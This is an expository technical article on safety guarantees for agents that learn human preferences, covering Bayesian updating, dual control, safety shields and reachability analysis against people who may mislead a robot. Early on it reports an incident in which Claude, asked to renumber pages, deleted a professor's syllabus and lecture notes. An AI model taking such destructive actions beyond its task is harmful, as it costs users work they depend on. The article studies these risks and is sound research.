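# Safety guarantees that depend on what an agent believes and expects to learn

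## Beliefs, learning and safety guarantees

A safety guarantee is a claim that a system will avoid certain bad outcomes if certain conditions hold. For a bridge, these conditions concern loads and materials. A value-learning agent is meant to serve people's preferences, which it does not know at first and must infer from what they do and say while it is already working for them. Some of the conditions for its safety therefore concern what it believes people want, how sure it is, and how it will revise that belief as it observes them.

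Such an agent has to act before it has finished learning, and some actions are hard to undo. Anthropic's Claude, whose task was to renumber pages, deleted the current syllabus and a year of lecture notes of William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago (Tom's Hardware, *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, November 2026). He recovered the files through Dropbox. Claude attributed the deletion to its own carelessness, so the cause was probably not a mistaken belief about what Baude wanted, but such a belief could easily have had the same result.

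### Updating a belief

Suppose an assistant program is tidying a user's drive and gives a probability of 0.9 to the hypothesis that the user wants old files deleted and 0.1 to the hypothesis that the user wants them kept. These two numbers are its belief state, the probabilities an agent gives at a particular moment to the hypotheses it considers. The user's type is the hidden fact about the user that the assistant is trying to infer.

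Bayes' rule fixes how the numbers should change when evidence comes in. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Suppose every sign the assistant sees is three times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. The user opening a five-year-old folder might be such a sign in favour of keeping it. The assistant starts at odds of 9 to 1 for deletion. One sign for keeping brings the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75, and a second brings them to 1 to 1, so two fairly weak signs are enough to take the assistant from confident to completely unsure.

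The result depends heavily on the agent's prior, the probability it starts with. A prior of 0.999 for deletion gives odds of 999 to 1. Six signs for keeping divide those odds by 729, which leaves deletion slightly ahead at a probability of 0.58, and a seventh puts keeping ahead. With a prior of 1, the agent cannot learn from the user at all, however many signs it sees, because "kept" starts with probability zero and zero times any likelihood ratio is zero.

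### Acting on a belief

The assistant can see file names and dates but not the user's wishes. The partially observable Markov decision process is the standard model for choosing actions when something relevant is hidden. Åström set out the general framework in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965), and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra brought it into artificial intelligence in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (1998).

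The model has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, and a reward for each action in each state. A function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a takes the world from state s to state s′. The agent never sees the state. It gets an observation o, and a function O(s′, a, o) gives the probability of that observation when action a has led to s′. If b(s) is the probability that the agent gives to state s, its new belief is

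b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum adjusts the old belief for the effects of the action, the factor O reweights the result by the evidence, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. When the hidden state is a preference that does not change, the sum leaves the belief unchanged and the formula reduces to the odds rule.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a robot in a row of four cells. The third cell is the goal, and the other three look alike. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise, and the robot stays where it is if it meets a wall. The robot starts with a third of its belief on each non-goal cell. Not seeing the goal is evidence about the robot's position, so after moving east twice without seeing it, the robot assigns probability 0.736 to the cell at the eastern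 end.

The model is useful because the belief state can stand in for the hidden facts. If the agent has computed it properly, nothing else in the history of actions and observations would help it predict the current state, so it can plan over belief states as though nothing were hidden. Planning for only the most likely state is not good enough in general, as Kaelbling and colleagues point out, because a lost robot may do best to stop and read a sign. The model also doesn't separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information, since almost every action does some of both, which is the starting point of dual control. For example, an assistant that asks before deleting gets an answer but also uses up some of the user's patience.

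All of this assumes a complete and correct model of the world. If O is wrong, the calculation still produces probabilities that add up to 1.

### What an agent can expect to learn

Before the assistant sees its next sign, it can work out what that sign might do to its belief. Let a sign for keeping turn up with probability 0.75 if the user wants the files kept and 0.25 if the user wants them deleted, and let signs for deletion go the other way round. By the assistant's own lights, the chance that the next sign favours keeping is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.3. That sign would lower its belief in "deleted" to 0.75. A sign for deletion, with probability 0.7, would raise it to 0.964. The average is

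0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.964 = 0.9

which is where the assistant started. This is no accident of the numbers. Weight each possible future belief by the probability of the evidence that would produce it, and the law of total probability returns the present belief. Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025), in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, give the proof and note that it holds however far ahead the agent looks, whether over the next observation or the next 100 billion. In one of their examples an analyst has watched five successes in a row and gives 0.84 to the hypothesis that the chance of success is something other than one half. A sixth success is likely (0.80) and would raise this to 0.90. A failure is unlikely (0.20) but would cut it to 0.60, and the two cancel exactly. Probability theorists call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale. In AI alignment the usual name is the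 title of Alignment Forum's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*.

An agent can still expect to become more certain. One common measure of uncertainty between two hypotheses is p(1 − p), which is largest at even odds and zero at certainty. For the assistant, this is 0.09 now, and the assistant expects it to fall to about 0.08 after one more sign. With enough signs, the assistant expects to become nearly sure of one hypothesis, but it can't be certain in advance which one. It has a 90% chance of becoming nearly sure of "deleted" and a 10% chance of becoming nearly sure of "kept".

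The result concerns the agent's own expectations, and an onlooker who knows more may expect the agent's beliefs to move in a particular direction. Someone who knows that the user wants the files kept expects the assistant's belief in "deleted" to fall from 0.9 to about 0.80 at the next sign. If someone has arranged for the assistant to see only signs that favor deletion, the belief will rise every time, each time by slightly more than the assistant expected.

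Whether deployed systems update as Bayesians is an empirical question. In *Martingale Score* (2025), He, Shirado and colleagues had language models reason about forecasting questions, contested opinions from an online debating forum and acceptance decisions on conference papers. A second model judged how confident each answer was at the start and end of the reasoning. A Bayesian reasoner's starting belief should not predict how that belief will change, but in these models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 4, it often did. They tended to move further towards the view they had initially favoured. Where the true answers were available, more of this drift was associated with lower accuracy. Scale may help, since *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models, tested before any fine-tuning, assign probabilities that fit the theorem better.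 Confidence inferred from text is only a rough measure of belief, and the models in both studies are now old. Still, a proof that assumes exact Bayesian updating does not apply to a language model without further argument.

### Three kinds of guarantee

Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, say that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the problem statement. They sort safety requirements by strength. A hard constraint must hold at every step whatever disturbance occurs, a probabilistic one must hold with at least a stated probability, and a soft one is only encouraged, for instance by limiting the expected total penalty for violations. These correspond to guarantees in the worst case, with high probability and on average, and each depends on the agent's beliefs in a different way.

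A worst-case guarantee requires a list of possibilities that includes the truth, but it doesn't require probabilities. Beliefs matter when the designer shortens the list so that the agent isn't too cautious to be useful. Suppose the assistant ignores any hypothesis with a probability below 0.05 and deletes files only if deletion is acceptable under all the others. If it gives a probability of 0.9 to the hypothesis that the files should be deleted and 0.1 to the hypothesis that they should be kept, it leaves them alone. One more sign in favor of deletion lowers the second probability to 0.036, so the assistant ignores that hypothesis and deletes the files. The guarantee now depends on the assumption that the assistant never gives the true hypothesis a probability below 0.05. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar assumption, called the inference hypothesis, that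 a road user's next action always fits some type to which the robot still gives at least a set minimum probability. With the minimum at 0.2, the simulated car had no failures in 1,000 trials. When the simulated person also acted like types to which the car gave a probability as low as 0.05, the car failed in 3.3% of trials.

A high-probability guarantee depends more on the probabilities being accurate. If the assistant may delete whenever the chance of error is below 5%, it will delete at 0.964, and about one user in 28 in that position will lose files they wanted, provided the prior is correct. If half of all users actually want their old files kept, the error rate after the same single sign is one in four. The length of the period matters too. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires the system to stay inside the allowed region for a whole run with probability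 at least 1 − δ. This is much stricter than requiring the same probability at each step, since a 99% chance of safety per step gives about a 37% chance of staying safe over 100 independent steps.

Designers who distrust the agent's probabilities can test the agent in simulation instead. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) builds on a method that simulates many runs from random starting points and counts the failures. If 299 runs all pass, designers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%. This guarantee still depends on an assumption, which is that the starting points and people the agent encounters in use resemble the simulated ones.

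A guarantee about the average outcome requires the right probabilities and the right values for each outcome. Suppose a wanted deletion has a value of 1 and an unwanted one has a value of −20. If the probability that a deletion is wanted is 0.9, the expected value of deleting is −1.1 and the assistant holds off. At 0.964, the expected value is about 0.25 and the assistant goes ahead. Such a guarantee still allows disaster for a particular user if enough other users gain. A low enough limit on the expected number of failures also limits the probability of failure. If the expected number is at most 0.01, the chance of any failure is at most 0.01. But a low probability of failure doesn't ensure a low expected number, since a 1% chance of a hundred failures gives an expected number of one.

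According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), soft constraints are preferable where no model is available because the agent learns about safety through experience. However, the agent can still try unsafe actions while it learns.

### How beliefs go wrong

A bad prior is the simplest fault. Evidence will eventually correct it if the agent gave the truth some probability to begin with, but an agent that starts with 0.999 probability on a false hypothesis may delete the files before it has seen enough evidence. If the agent's hypotheses don't include the truth, evidence cannot correct the error. For example, the user may want old files moved to a backup disk when the assistant considers only "deleted" and "kept". The assistant will then divide all its probability between those two, and may become very sure of one of them.

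The agent can also have a bad model of how evidence arises. Suppose the assistant notices three folders that nobody has opened for a year and counts them as three signs for deletion, which raises its confidence from 0.9 to 0.996. If the user was on leave all year, the three signs have a single cause and should count as one at most. More data of this kind makes the assistant more confident but no better informed. Evidence from people's behaviour is especially hard to model. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies a robot that infers a person's goal from their actions, where the meaning of each action depends on how the person chooses actions in general. Someone who knows that the robot is watching may act differently in order to teach it, and a robot that does not allow for this will misinterpret what they do. An agent is misspecified if the truth is not among the hypotheses it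 considers or if its model of how evidence arises is wrong.

Someone may also plant evidence. A colleague who wants the files gone could leave a note in the folder saying that everything in it is obsolete. If the assistant knew that the colleague would write the note whether or not the files were obsolete, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the note would do no harm. Planted evidence therefore works largely through a bad model of evidence, but it deserves separate treatment because a deceiver picks the most damaging errors, and there is no reason to expect those to average out. A deceiver can also do harm by keeping the agent uncertain. In a simulation that Hu describes, an adversarial pedestrian learned to move so that the car's belief stayed close to even between "pedestrian" and "Segway rider", which kept the car from finding out in time how fast the person could go.

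### Five answers

Researchers have proposed five main ways for an agent to act well while its beliefs may still be wrong. In dual control, the agent chooses actions partly for what it will learn from them. Safety analysis in belief space, which comes from robotics, identifies the situations from which a robot can avoid failure even against a deceptive person, as long as that person's actions fit some type of person the robot still considers plausible. In assistance games, including the small one known as the off-switch game, the agent leaves decisions to a person because it is unsure what that person wants. A pessimistic agent judges each action by the worst hypothesis that is still plausible given the evidence. Researchers working on corrigibility aim to design an agent that accepts correction and shutdown however confident it has become.

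## Planning for what will be learned: dual control

A dual controller looks for the action with the lowest expected cost, counting both the action's direct effect on the system and the value of what the controller will learn from it. Feldbaum (1960) introduced the idea in *Dual control theory. I* while comparing problems in automatic control with problems in communication theory. Rantzer's *Dual Control Revisited* illustrates it with an antenna that has to point at a target. The controller can measure only signal strength, which reveals how far off the antenna is but not on which side. It has to turn the antenna one way to see whether the signal improves, and that first turn may well make the signal worse.

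### The Bellman equation over beliefs

Let x be the physical situation and b the agent's belief state. Together they form the joint state. Let ℓ(x, u) be the immediate cost of taking action u in situation x, and let Vₖ(x, b) be the lowest expected cost from step k to the end of the task. Then

Vₖ(x, b) = minimum over u of { ℓ(x, u) + E[Vₖ₊₁(x′, b′)] }

Here x′ is the next situation and b′ is the agent's updated belief after seeing x′. The average is over the hypotheses in b, the things a person might do under each of them, and random disturbances. In principle, the designer solves the equation backwards from the last step. Hu and Fisac (2022), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, use this form for a robot moving near people. They point out that the optimal policy probes a person only as far as doing so lowers the robot's expected cost. The equation contains no separate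 reward for gaining information, so the agent won't accept a higher expected cost to learn something it can't use.

The file assistant from the previous section is a small example, with values in place of costs. At its starting belief it leaves the old files alone, for a value of 0. Suppose it can first show the user a list of old folders and watch for one more sign. A sign for deletion, which has a probability of 0.7, would make deleting worthwhile, with an expected value of 0.25. After a sign for keeping, the assistant would still do nothing. Showing the list is therefore worth 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175, all of it because the assistant can act differently after different signs. The assistant should show the list if trying the user's patience lowers the value by less than that.

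In some systems this kind of planning is unnecessary because actions don't affect how much the controller learns. Bar-Shalom and Tse worked out the condition in 1974, as *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) recounts. An action has no dual effect if the spread of the controller's belief about the hidden state is the same whatever the controller has done. In a linear system with known parameters and quadratic costs, the controller then loses nothing by acting as if its current best estimate were the truth, a property called certainty equivalence. This no longer holds in general when actions change the quality of the observations or when an unknown number multiplies the action.

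### Certainty-equivalent, cautious and dual controllers

The simplest system with an unknown multiplier has the output

y = bu + e

where u is the action, e is noise with mean zero and variance σ², and b, from here on, is a gain that the controller doesn't know. Its belief about the gain has mean b̂ and variance p. The controller wants y to be close to a target w and pays the square of the miss.

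A certainty-equivalent controller takes b̂ for the true gain and sets u = w/b̂. A cautious controller minimises the expected cost of the present step, which is

E[(y − w)²] = (b̂u − w)² + pu² + σ²

The term pu² is there because a large action through a poorly known gain has a poorly known result. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives 2b̂(b̂u − w) + 2pu = 0, and so

u = b̂w/(b̂² + p)

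*Stochastic Adaptive Control* (Ritschel, 2025) derives a more general law that reduces to this one when the output depends only on the current action. If b̂ and w are both 1, the certainty-equivalent action is 1 however uncertain the gain, while the cautious action is 0.5 when p = 1 and 0.1 when p = 9. This caution is sensible for a single step. Leaving out the noise, which no action can remove, the expected cost at p = 9 is 9 for the certainty-equivalent action, 1 for doing nothing and 0.9 for the cautious action.

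Over many steps, however, the cautious controller can fall into a trap. If the belief and the noise are Gaussian, the variance p′ after one observation satisfies

1/p′ = 1/p + u²/σ²

so small actions teach little. With σ² = 1, an action of 1 would cut the variance from 9 to 0.9, while the cautious action of 0.1 cuts it only to 8.26. Suppose the gain also drifts, enough to add 1 to the variance before the next step. The variance is then 9.26, higher than at the start, and if the estimate hasn't moved, the next action is smaller still. Wittenmark (1971), in *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control*, was already using the name "turn-off" for this. According to Ritschel, cautious control suits systems whose parameters are constant or nearly so and is unsuitable for time-varying systems in general. There is one case in which even a constant gain gives no protection. If b̂ is exactly zero,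 the cautious action is zero and the controller learns nothing at all.

A dual controller also counts the value of a smaller p at later steps. On the last step it behaves like the cautious controller, because no later step can use the information. Before that, it will often accept a worse result now for a better estimate later. *Dual Control of an Integrator Using Neuro-Dynamic Programming* (Cervin, 1998) approximated such a controller for a simple system with a drifting gain and found that it did much better than both the certainty-equivalent and the cautious controllers.

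Many practical designs start from the cautious controller and add some probing, as Wittenmark (2002), in *Adaptive dual control*, describes. The designer can set a minimum size for actions, add a deliberate disturbance, or put a term for the quality of the estimate into the cost. One version of the last method, in Ritschel's lecture, gives the following law for the system above:

u = b̂w/(b̂² − ρp)

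Setting ρ = −1 gives the cautious controller, ρ = 0 gives the certainty-equivalent one, and a positive ρ gives one that actively learns. Choosing ρ is difficult because the action can be very sensitive to p. With b̂ = w = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the action is 1.11 when p = 1 but 10 when p = 9, which is ten times the certainty-equivalent action.

### A test of caution and probing

*Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976) splits the expected cost of an action into three terms. The first is the cost if the controller's estimates were exact. The second, the caution term, is the cost from uncertainty that the action cannot reduce but can make more or less costly. The third, the probing term, is the cost from uncertainty that will remain when the controller makes its later decisions. In the paper's example, a larger first action raises the caution term and lowers the probing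 term.

The example has two steps. The state starts at zero and follows

x(k+1) = ax(k) + bu(k) + c + v(k)

where v is noise. The controller knows a and c and sees x exactly, but it has only a prior for the gain b. It pays for the distance of x from zero and for the size of its actions. In cases I and IV, a = 0.7 and c = 3.5, so the state drifts away unless the controller pushes back. The variance of the prior is 0.5. Its mean is −0.5 in case I and zero in case IV, where actions are also cheaper.

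Bar-Shalom and Tse compared their approximate dual controller with four others: certainty equivalence, a cautious rule that plans at each step as if no further observations will come, and two adaptive rules, one by MacRae and one by Chow. They estimated every cost from 10,000 simulated runs and found the optimum by searching over first actions.

| Controller | Case I: first action | Case I: cost | Case IV: first action | Case IV: cost |
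|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty-equivalent | 2.53 | 18.158 | 0 | 24.10 |
| Cautious | 1.71 | 17.239 | 0 | 24.10 |
| MacRae | 1.74 | 17.246 | 0 | 24.10 |
| Chow | 1.998 | 17.396 | 0 | 24.10 |
| Approximate dual | 1.33 | 17.350 | 2.40 | 18.70 |
| Optimum | 1.63 | 17.230 | 1.67 | 17.60 |

Case IV is the best argument for dual control. The gain is as likely to be positive as negative, so a first push is as likely to hurt as to help, and on average it only adds cost. The four other controllers therefore do nothing at the first step, and because they have learned nothing, they do nothing at the second step either. The dual controller pushes anyway and uses the direction the state moves to choose its second action. It pushes harder than is optimal but still gets about five sixths of the possible saving.

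Case I is much less favourable to the dual approximation, which did worse than the cautious rule and MacRae's by less than 1%. The cautious rule beat the dual approximation in all six cases other than case IV. The exact optimum can't lose to any rival on average, so these losses must come from the approximation. Bar-Shalom and Tse explain that the simpler rules did so well because the horizon was short and because, except in case IV, the controllers learned about the gain by accident while trying to control the state. They conclude that none of the algorithms was superior overall. Deliberate probing seems to matter most when an agent would otherwise do nothing informative.

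### When a probe is worth its price

*D-World* gives a simple rule for robots. Suppose a robot is about to attempt a delicate step and can either test first or go straight ahead. According to *D-World* (2026), testing first takes less time on average only if q, the chance of success without a test, satisfies

q < 1 − C_probe/C_fail

where C_probe and C_fail are the time costs of a test and of a failure. If a failure wastes ten minutes and a test takes one, the robot should test whenever its chance of success is below 0.9. The time that remains matters as well. In *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (2026), a policy of occasional probes can gain an advantage over a controller that ignores observations, and this advantage grows in proportion to the length of the run. The policy stops probing near the end. In less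 favourable conditions its probes cost more than the information is worth.

Planning for the worst case instead of the average can rule out probing. *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (2026) considers a controller that doesn't know how strongly its system's state feeds back on itself. Δ measures how strong the feedback could be. If the controller starts from rest with a probe of size η, the worst-case peak is at least ηΔ higher than it needs to be, because the feedback can amplify the probe one step before any information arrives. So the best controller does nothing until something else disturbs the system.

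Rantzer (2026), in *Minimax optimal dual control*, also plans for the worst case but finds that the best policy adds a random component to its actions while the data are insufficient, and becomes certainty-equivalent once there are enough. For a related class of systems, *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (2025) gives an explicit threshold for the switch. Rantzer's finding is compatible with the previous result because the two measure performance differently and, probably more importantly, involve different unknowns. In Rantzer's problem, the effect of the controller's input is unknown and can be learned only by using that input. Unknown feedback within the system, by contrast, becomes visible as soon as a disturbance moves the state. A person's preferences include both kinds of unknown, since ordinary behaviour reveals some of them and others come out only if someone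 asks.

### Probing a driver's intentions

Roboticists use the term belief-space planning for choosing actions by their effects on the joint state, so that the plan accounts for future learning. Solving the Bellman equation exactly is infeasible for almost any realistic task. Lindoff, Holst and Wittenmark (1999), in *Analysis of Approximations to Dual Control*, attribute the difficulty to alternating minimisations and averages. The best action now depends on an average over observations, each of which leads to another choice of best action, and so on. The number of possible beliefs adds to the difficulty. If a planner rounds every probability to the nearest tenth, there are 286 possible belief states over four hypotheses and 92,378 over ten, and it has to consider each of them in combination with every physical situation. Åström and Helmersson (1986), in *Dual Control of an Integrator with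 Unknown Gain*, discuss numerical problems even for an integrator with a single constant unknown gain, one of the simplest systems in control theory.

Approximations are either explicit or implicit. Explicit methods add a term to the cost function that rewards information, typically the expected reduction in the belief's entropy multiplied by a weight that the designer has to tune. Implicit methods approximate the Bellman equation, so the calculation accounts for the value of information without a separate term.

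Hu and Fisac used implicit dual control for a car that wants to overtake another. The hidden facts are which lane the other driver prefers and how attentive the driver is. The planner builds a tree of possible futures from a small sample of hypotheses and updates the belief along each branch as if its events had happened. To keep the tree small, it branches for only the first few steps and assumes no further learning from observation after that. The car takes the first action, then plans again.

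In one simulated trial, the driver at first preferred the right lane and later switched to the left. The dual planner brought the car up along the centre of the road, where the driver's reactions were informative and the car had room to escape on either side. The planners that did not probe all collided with the driver. Across 100 trials for each setting of the planner, the dual controller offered a better trade-off between collisions and cost than the other methods, including an explicit method with a carefully tuned bonus. But its collision rate was only "always below 15%", so although it may be better than the alternatives, it is not safe.

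### Low expected cost is not a guarantee

The main objection to dual control as an answer to the safety problem is that minimising expected cost doesn't rule anything out. If a collision counts as a cost of 1,000 and a probe saves 2 on average, the planner will accept any probe that adds less than a 0.2% chance of collision. Raising the penalty lowers the accepted risk without removing it. Hu (2025), in *From Gambits to Assurances*, asks whether it would be enough for an autonomous car to avoid hitting a fallen cyclist 99.9% of the time, and argues that statistical performance needs the support of strict guarantees under stated operating conditions. The early history of adaptive control is a warning. Rantzer recalls that engineers developed several adaptive schemes for aircraft between 1950 and 1970 with no supporting analysis, and lists the crash of an X-15 rocket plane in November 1967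 among the disasters in flight tests.

Probing can also cause harm when the unknown system is a person. Driving close to another car to find out whether its driver will give way puts that driver at risk. The assistant could learn a lot about a user by deleting a folder to see whether they object, but the user could lose files they need. A planner avoids such experiments only to the extent that its cost function includes the harm.

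Hu, Isele and colleagues (2023), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Safe and Efficient Interaction Planning*, address this with a safety filter, which they call a shield. The designer first finds a safe set of physical states that includes no failures and in which a fallback policy can keep the car whatever the other driver does. At each step, the filter checks the dual planner's proposed action. If a move by the other driver or a disturbance could then take the car out of the safe set, the fallback policy takes over. Otherwise, the car takes the planner's action.

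The proof of safety is by induction. If the car is in the safe set now, it will be there at the next step, because either the proposed action cannot take it out or the fallback keeps it in. The same argument applies at every later step. The proof does not depend on the belief state. The planner can be badly wrong about the other driver's intentions and the car will still not collide, as long as the driver's actions and the disturbances stay within their assumed limits, the model of the vehicles is right, and the car can see where everyone is. Hu and colleagues admit that perfect observation is often unrealistic.

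A shield alone leads to poor driving, because a planner that doesn't expect to be overruled keeps triggering emergency manoeuvres. In the 2023 paper's illustration, a planner that probed without regard to the shield drove aggressively and set off "near-miss" overrides. *SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021) had already proposed that the planner anticipate the shield. The 2023 design combines this with dual control and also accounts for the other driver's response to a probe. The planner predicts where in its tree of possible futures the shield would intervene, and counts those interventions against a plan along with its other criteria. It still probes, but it tends to avoid probes that would end in an emergency.

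In 50 simulated overtaking trials, the combined design had no collisions. Its average cost was 1.30, against 1.61 for the unshielded dual planner tuned until it had no collisions either. At a crossing with a pedestrian, the figures were 1.25 and 1.67, again with no collisions for the shielded design. Fifty trials without a collision alone show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 6%, so the guarantee depends on the proof. The trials are better evidence about efficiency, though the people in them were simulated. When Hu and colleagues replayed 50 recorded human drives from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset with every planner shielded, the combined design had an average cost of 1.09, against 1.89 for the certainty-equivalent planner. The recorded drivers couldn't react to a probe, and some of the other differences between planners were no longer statistically significant.

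They also ran five trials per planner with physical one-tenth-scale cars. All the planners had a shield, and none broke the safety rules. In a representative run, the car that did not actively probe became too cautious to overtake, much like the cautious controller with an uncertain gain. The car that probed without anticipating the shield did overtake, but it wobbled when an emergency manoeuvre began.

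The shielded design answers the objection only for harms that a designer can describe in advance as physical states to avoid. It does not prevent a car from frightening or annoying a driver while staying just within the limits. The shield covers even less for a value-learning agent, because whether deleting a folder is a failure depends on the preference the agent is trying to learn. A designer can still forbid deletion without a backup, a rule that is safe whatever the user wants, and let the assistant probe within that limit.

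Ignoring beliefs also makes the shield more restrictive. *Safety with Agency* (2025) notes that filters that guard against every possible human action can make robots overly conservative. A car that has watched another driver give way for several seconds must still leave as much room as it would for a driver it had just encountered. If the shield used what the car has learned, the car could leave less room, but a driver who misled the car could then weaken the guarantee.

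## Safety against a person who may mislead the agent

The purely robust policy guards against every type of person at all times. A person cannot mislead a car that follows it, because the car ignores what the person has done, but the car may hardly move. Hu asks how to judge a 99.9% success rate with fallen cyclists if the car can reach it only by always stopping until the person is out of the way.

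In *Deception Game*, Hu and colleagues propose a less cautious standard. The car should be safe against the worst behaviour that is still plausible given what it has observed. The safety analysis should also account for how the car's belief will change during the encounter, including changes the other person causes on purpose.

### Working backwards from failure

Both policies rest on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method that works backwards from failures. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) illustrate it in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* with two aircraft that must stay at least five miles apart. The analyst first marks every state in which the aircraft are too close, then every state from which one pilot could force them too close however well the other flew. The remaining states form the largest possible safe set.

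To compute it, the analyst replaces a yes-or-no question with a number. Let g(x) be the safety margin in situation x, for instance the gap between the car and the person, with a negative value for a failure. Let u be the robot's action, a the other person's action and f(x, u, a) the situation that follows. The Isaacs equation is

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over a of V(f(x, u, a)) }

In dual control V was an expected cost, but here V(x) is the smallest margin that will ever occur from x onwards if the robot acts as well as possible and the other person does the worst they can. The robot chooses u to maximize the future margin, and the person then chooses a to minimize it. The outer minimum is needed because a good margin later doesn't undo a collision now. Wherever V(x) is zero or more, the robot can stay safe by always taking the action that attains the maximum.

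The equation is named after Rufus Isaacs, who studied such games at the RAND Corporation in the early 1950s. In one of his problems, the driver of a fast car that turns badly tries to run down a slow but agile pedestrian. The person in the equation moves second and can adapt to the robot's choice, which real pedestrians can't do instantly. Bansal and colleagues explain that a worst-case guarantee still needs this assumption because, whatever the robot chooses, one of the things that might happen will be the worst for that choice.

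Hu and colleagues assume that a pedestrian can walk across the road at up to 2 metres per second in either direction, and that someone on a Segway, an electric scooter that the rider stands on, can travel at up to 8 metres per second in one direction only. Suppose that direction is towards the car's path, the person is 10 metres from the path, and the car needs two seconds to get past. A Segway rider could cover 16 metres in that time, so V, the worst-case distance remaining when the car is clear, is −6 if the car sets off now, and the robust car waits. If the person never moves, it waits for ever. If the car could be sure that the person was on foot, they could cover only 4 metres, V would be 6, and the car could go.

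A safety filter can use V directly, taking over only when V would be negative at the next state. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* that switching this late interferes least in principle but can make the motion erratic. Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026) show in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* that some standard theorems linking V to the safe set lack necessary conditions, so a state where V is exactly zero may be safe or unsafe. They don't think practitioners need to worry, and a designer can avoid the problem by requiring V to stay above a small positive margin.

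Computation is a much bigger obstacle. An exact solution needs a grid over all the states. With 50 points along each dimension, the grid has about 300 million points in five dimensions and about 4 × 10³⁰ in eighteen. Hu puts the practical limit at seven dimensions. Beyond that, designers usually train a neural network to approximate V, and the guarantee no longer follows from the equation alone.

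### Learning as a kind of motion

A robot that learns could solve the Isaacs equation again after each observation, guarding only against the types it currently considers likely. Hu and colleagues object that such a robot plans as though it would never learn more. It may brake for a danger that another second of observation would rule out, or drive into a position that is safe only if its current belief is right.

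The alternative is to model the robot's belief as a state that changes with the person's actions, much as a car's position changes with its speed and steering. The belief follows an update rule that the designer can analyse in advance. Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, combined the person's position and the robot's belief into one joint state and computed which joint states the person's behaviour could lead to. Their predictor used probabilities only to drop actions that fell below a threshold under the current belief, and treated all the others as equally possible.

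This made the robot less dependent on having the right model. In one simulation, the robot considered two possible destinations for a person, who instead walked straight ahead to a third between them. With a standard Bayesian predictor, the robot gave too little probability to that path and ran into the person. With the new predictor, it still treated walking straight ahead as likely and went around the person.

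The same calculation shows how long a person can keep a robot from learning what they intend to do. In another example, the robot started with a probability of 0.9 that a person was moving at random, but the person meant to walk straight. The robot needed 3.2 seconds to become 90% sure of the truth if the person's movements were as informative as possible, and 11.2 seconds if they were as uninformative as possible. Learning was slowest when the person kept walking 15 degrees off the straight line, the least likely direction that the threshold allowed.

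Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, used these learning times for planning. Their car wants to turn left at a crossing while an oncoming driver may either turn or go straight. A contingency planner guards against both possibilities up to a branching time, and after that only against the one the car then believes in. If it branches too early, the car may have no safe plan left. When the car began with even odds and branched after about a third of a second, the smallest gap between the two cars averaged −0.76 metres, meaning they overlapped. When it branched at the longest time learning could take, the smallest gap averaged 0.55 metres, and the car ended up 3.42 metres from its goal on average, compared with 6.88 metres for a planner that guarded against both possibilities throughout.

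The calculation of the longest time that learning could take covers only drivers whose every action has a probability of at least 0.27 given their true goal. Bajcsy and colleagues point out that without some such limit, the driver could act purely to confuse, which would make the worst case very long. With a similar limit, they computed that the most deceptive way to walk across a living room was a zigzag.

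Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, similarly account for a robot's confidence in its model of people. They compute a person's possible future positions beforehand for every level of confidence, and the robot looks up the set for its current confidence as it moves. In all these designs, though, the robot learns only by watching, and the analysis leaves out what it could do to make a person reveal more.

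### The inference hypothesis and the guarantee

Hu and colleagues include the robot's own influence. They combine the physical state x and the robot's belief b into a joint state z, and a single function F gives the next joint state. The next physical state depends on what both the robot and the person do, while the next belief depends on the robot's update rule and what it observes. Every move the person makes therefore changes both the physical state and the robot's belief, and a clever opponent will plan for both effects.

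Each type θ has a known set of actions, A(θ, x), that a person of that type might take in situation x. The robot guards against

Â(z) = all actions in A(θ, x) for any type θ with b(θ) ≥ ε

where ε is a threshold that the designer chooses. In this notation, the inference hypothesis is that the person's next action always lies in Â(z). The Isaacs equation becomes

V(z) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over a in Â(z) of V(F(z, u, a)) }

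The state now includes the belief, and the person's options depend on that belief. The full version also allows for bounded noise and adds a target that the robot must reach, so a car that waits forever does not succeed.

By their Proposition 1, if the person's action lies in Â(z) at every step, then from any joint state with V(z) ≥ 0 the robot has a strategy that reaches the target without a failure. This follows from ordinary reachability theory, because the joint state is a larger state that changes in a known way.

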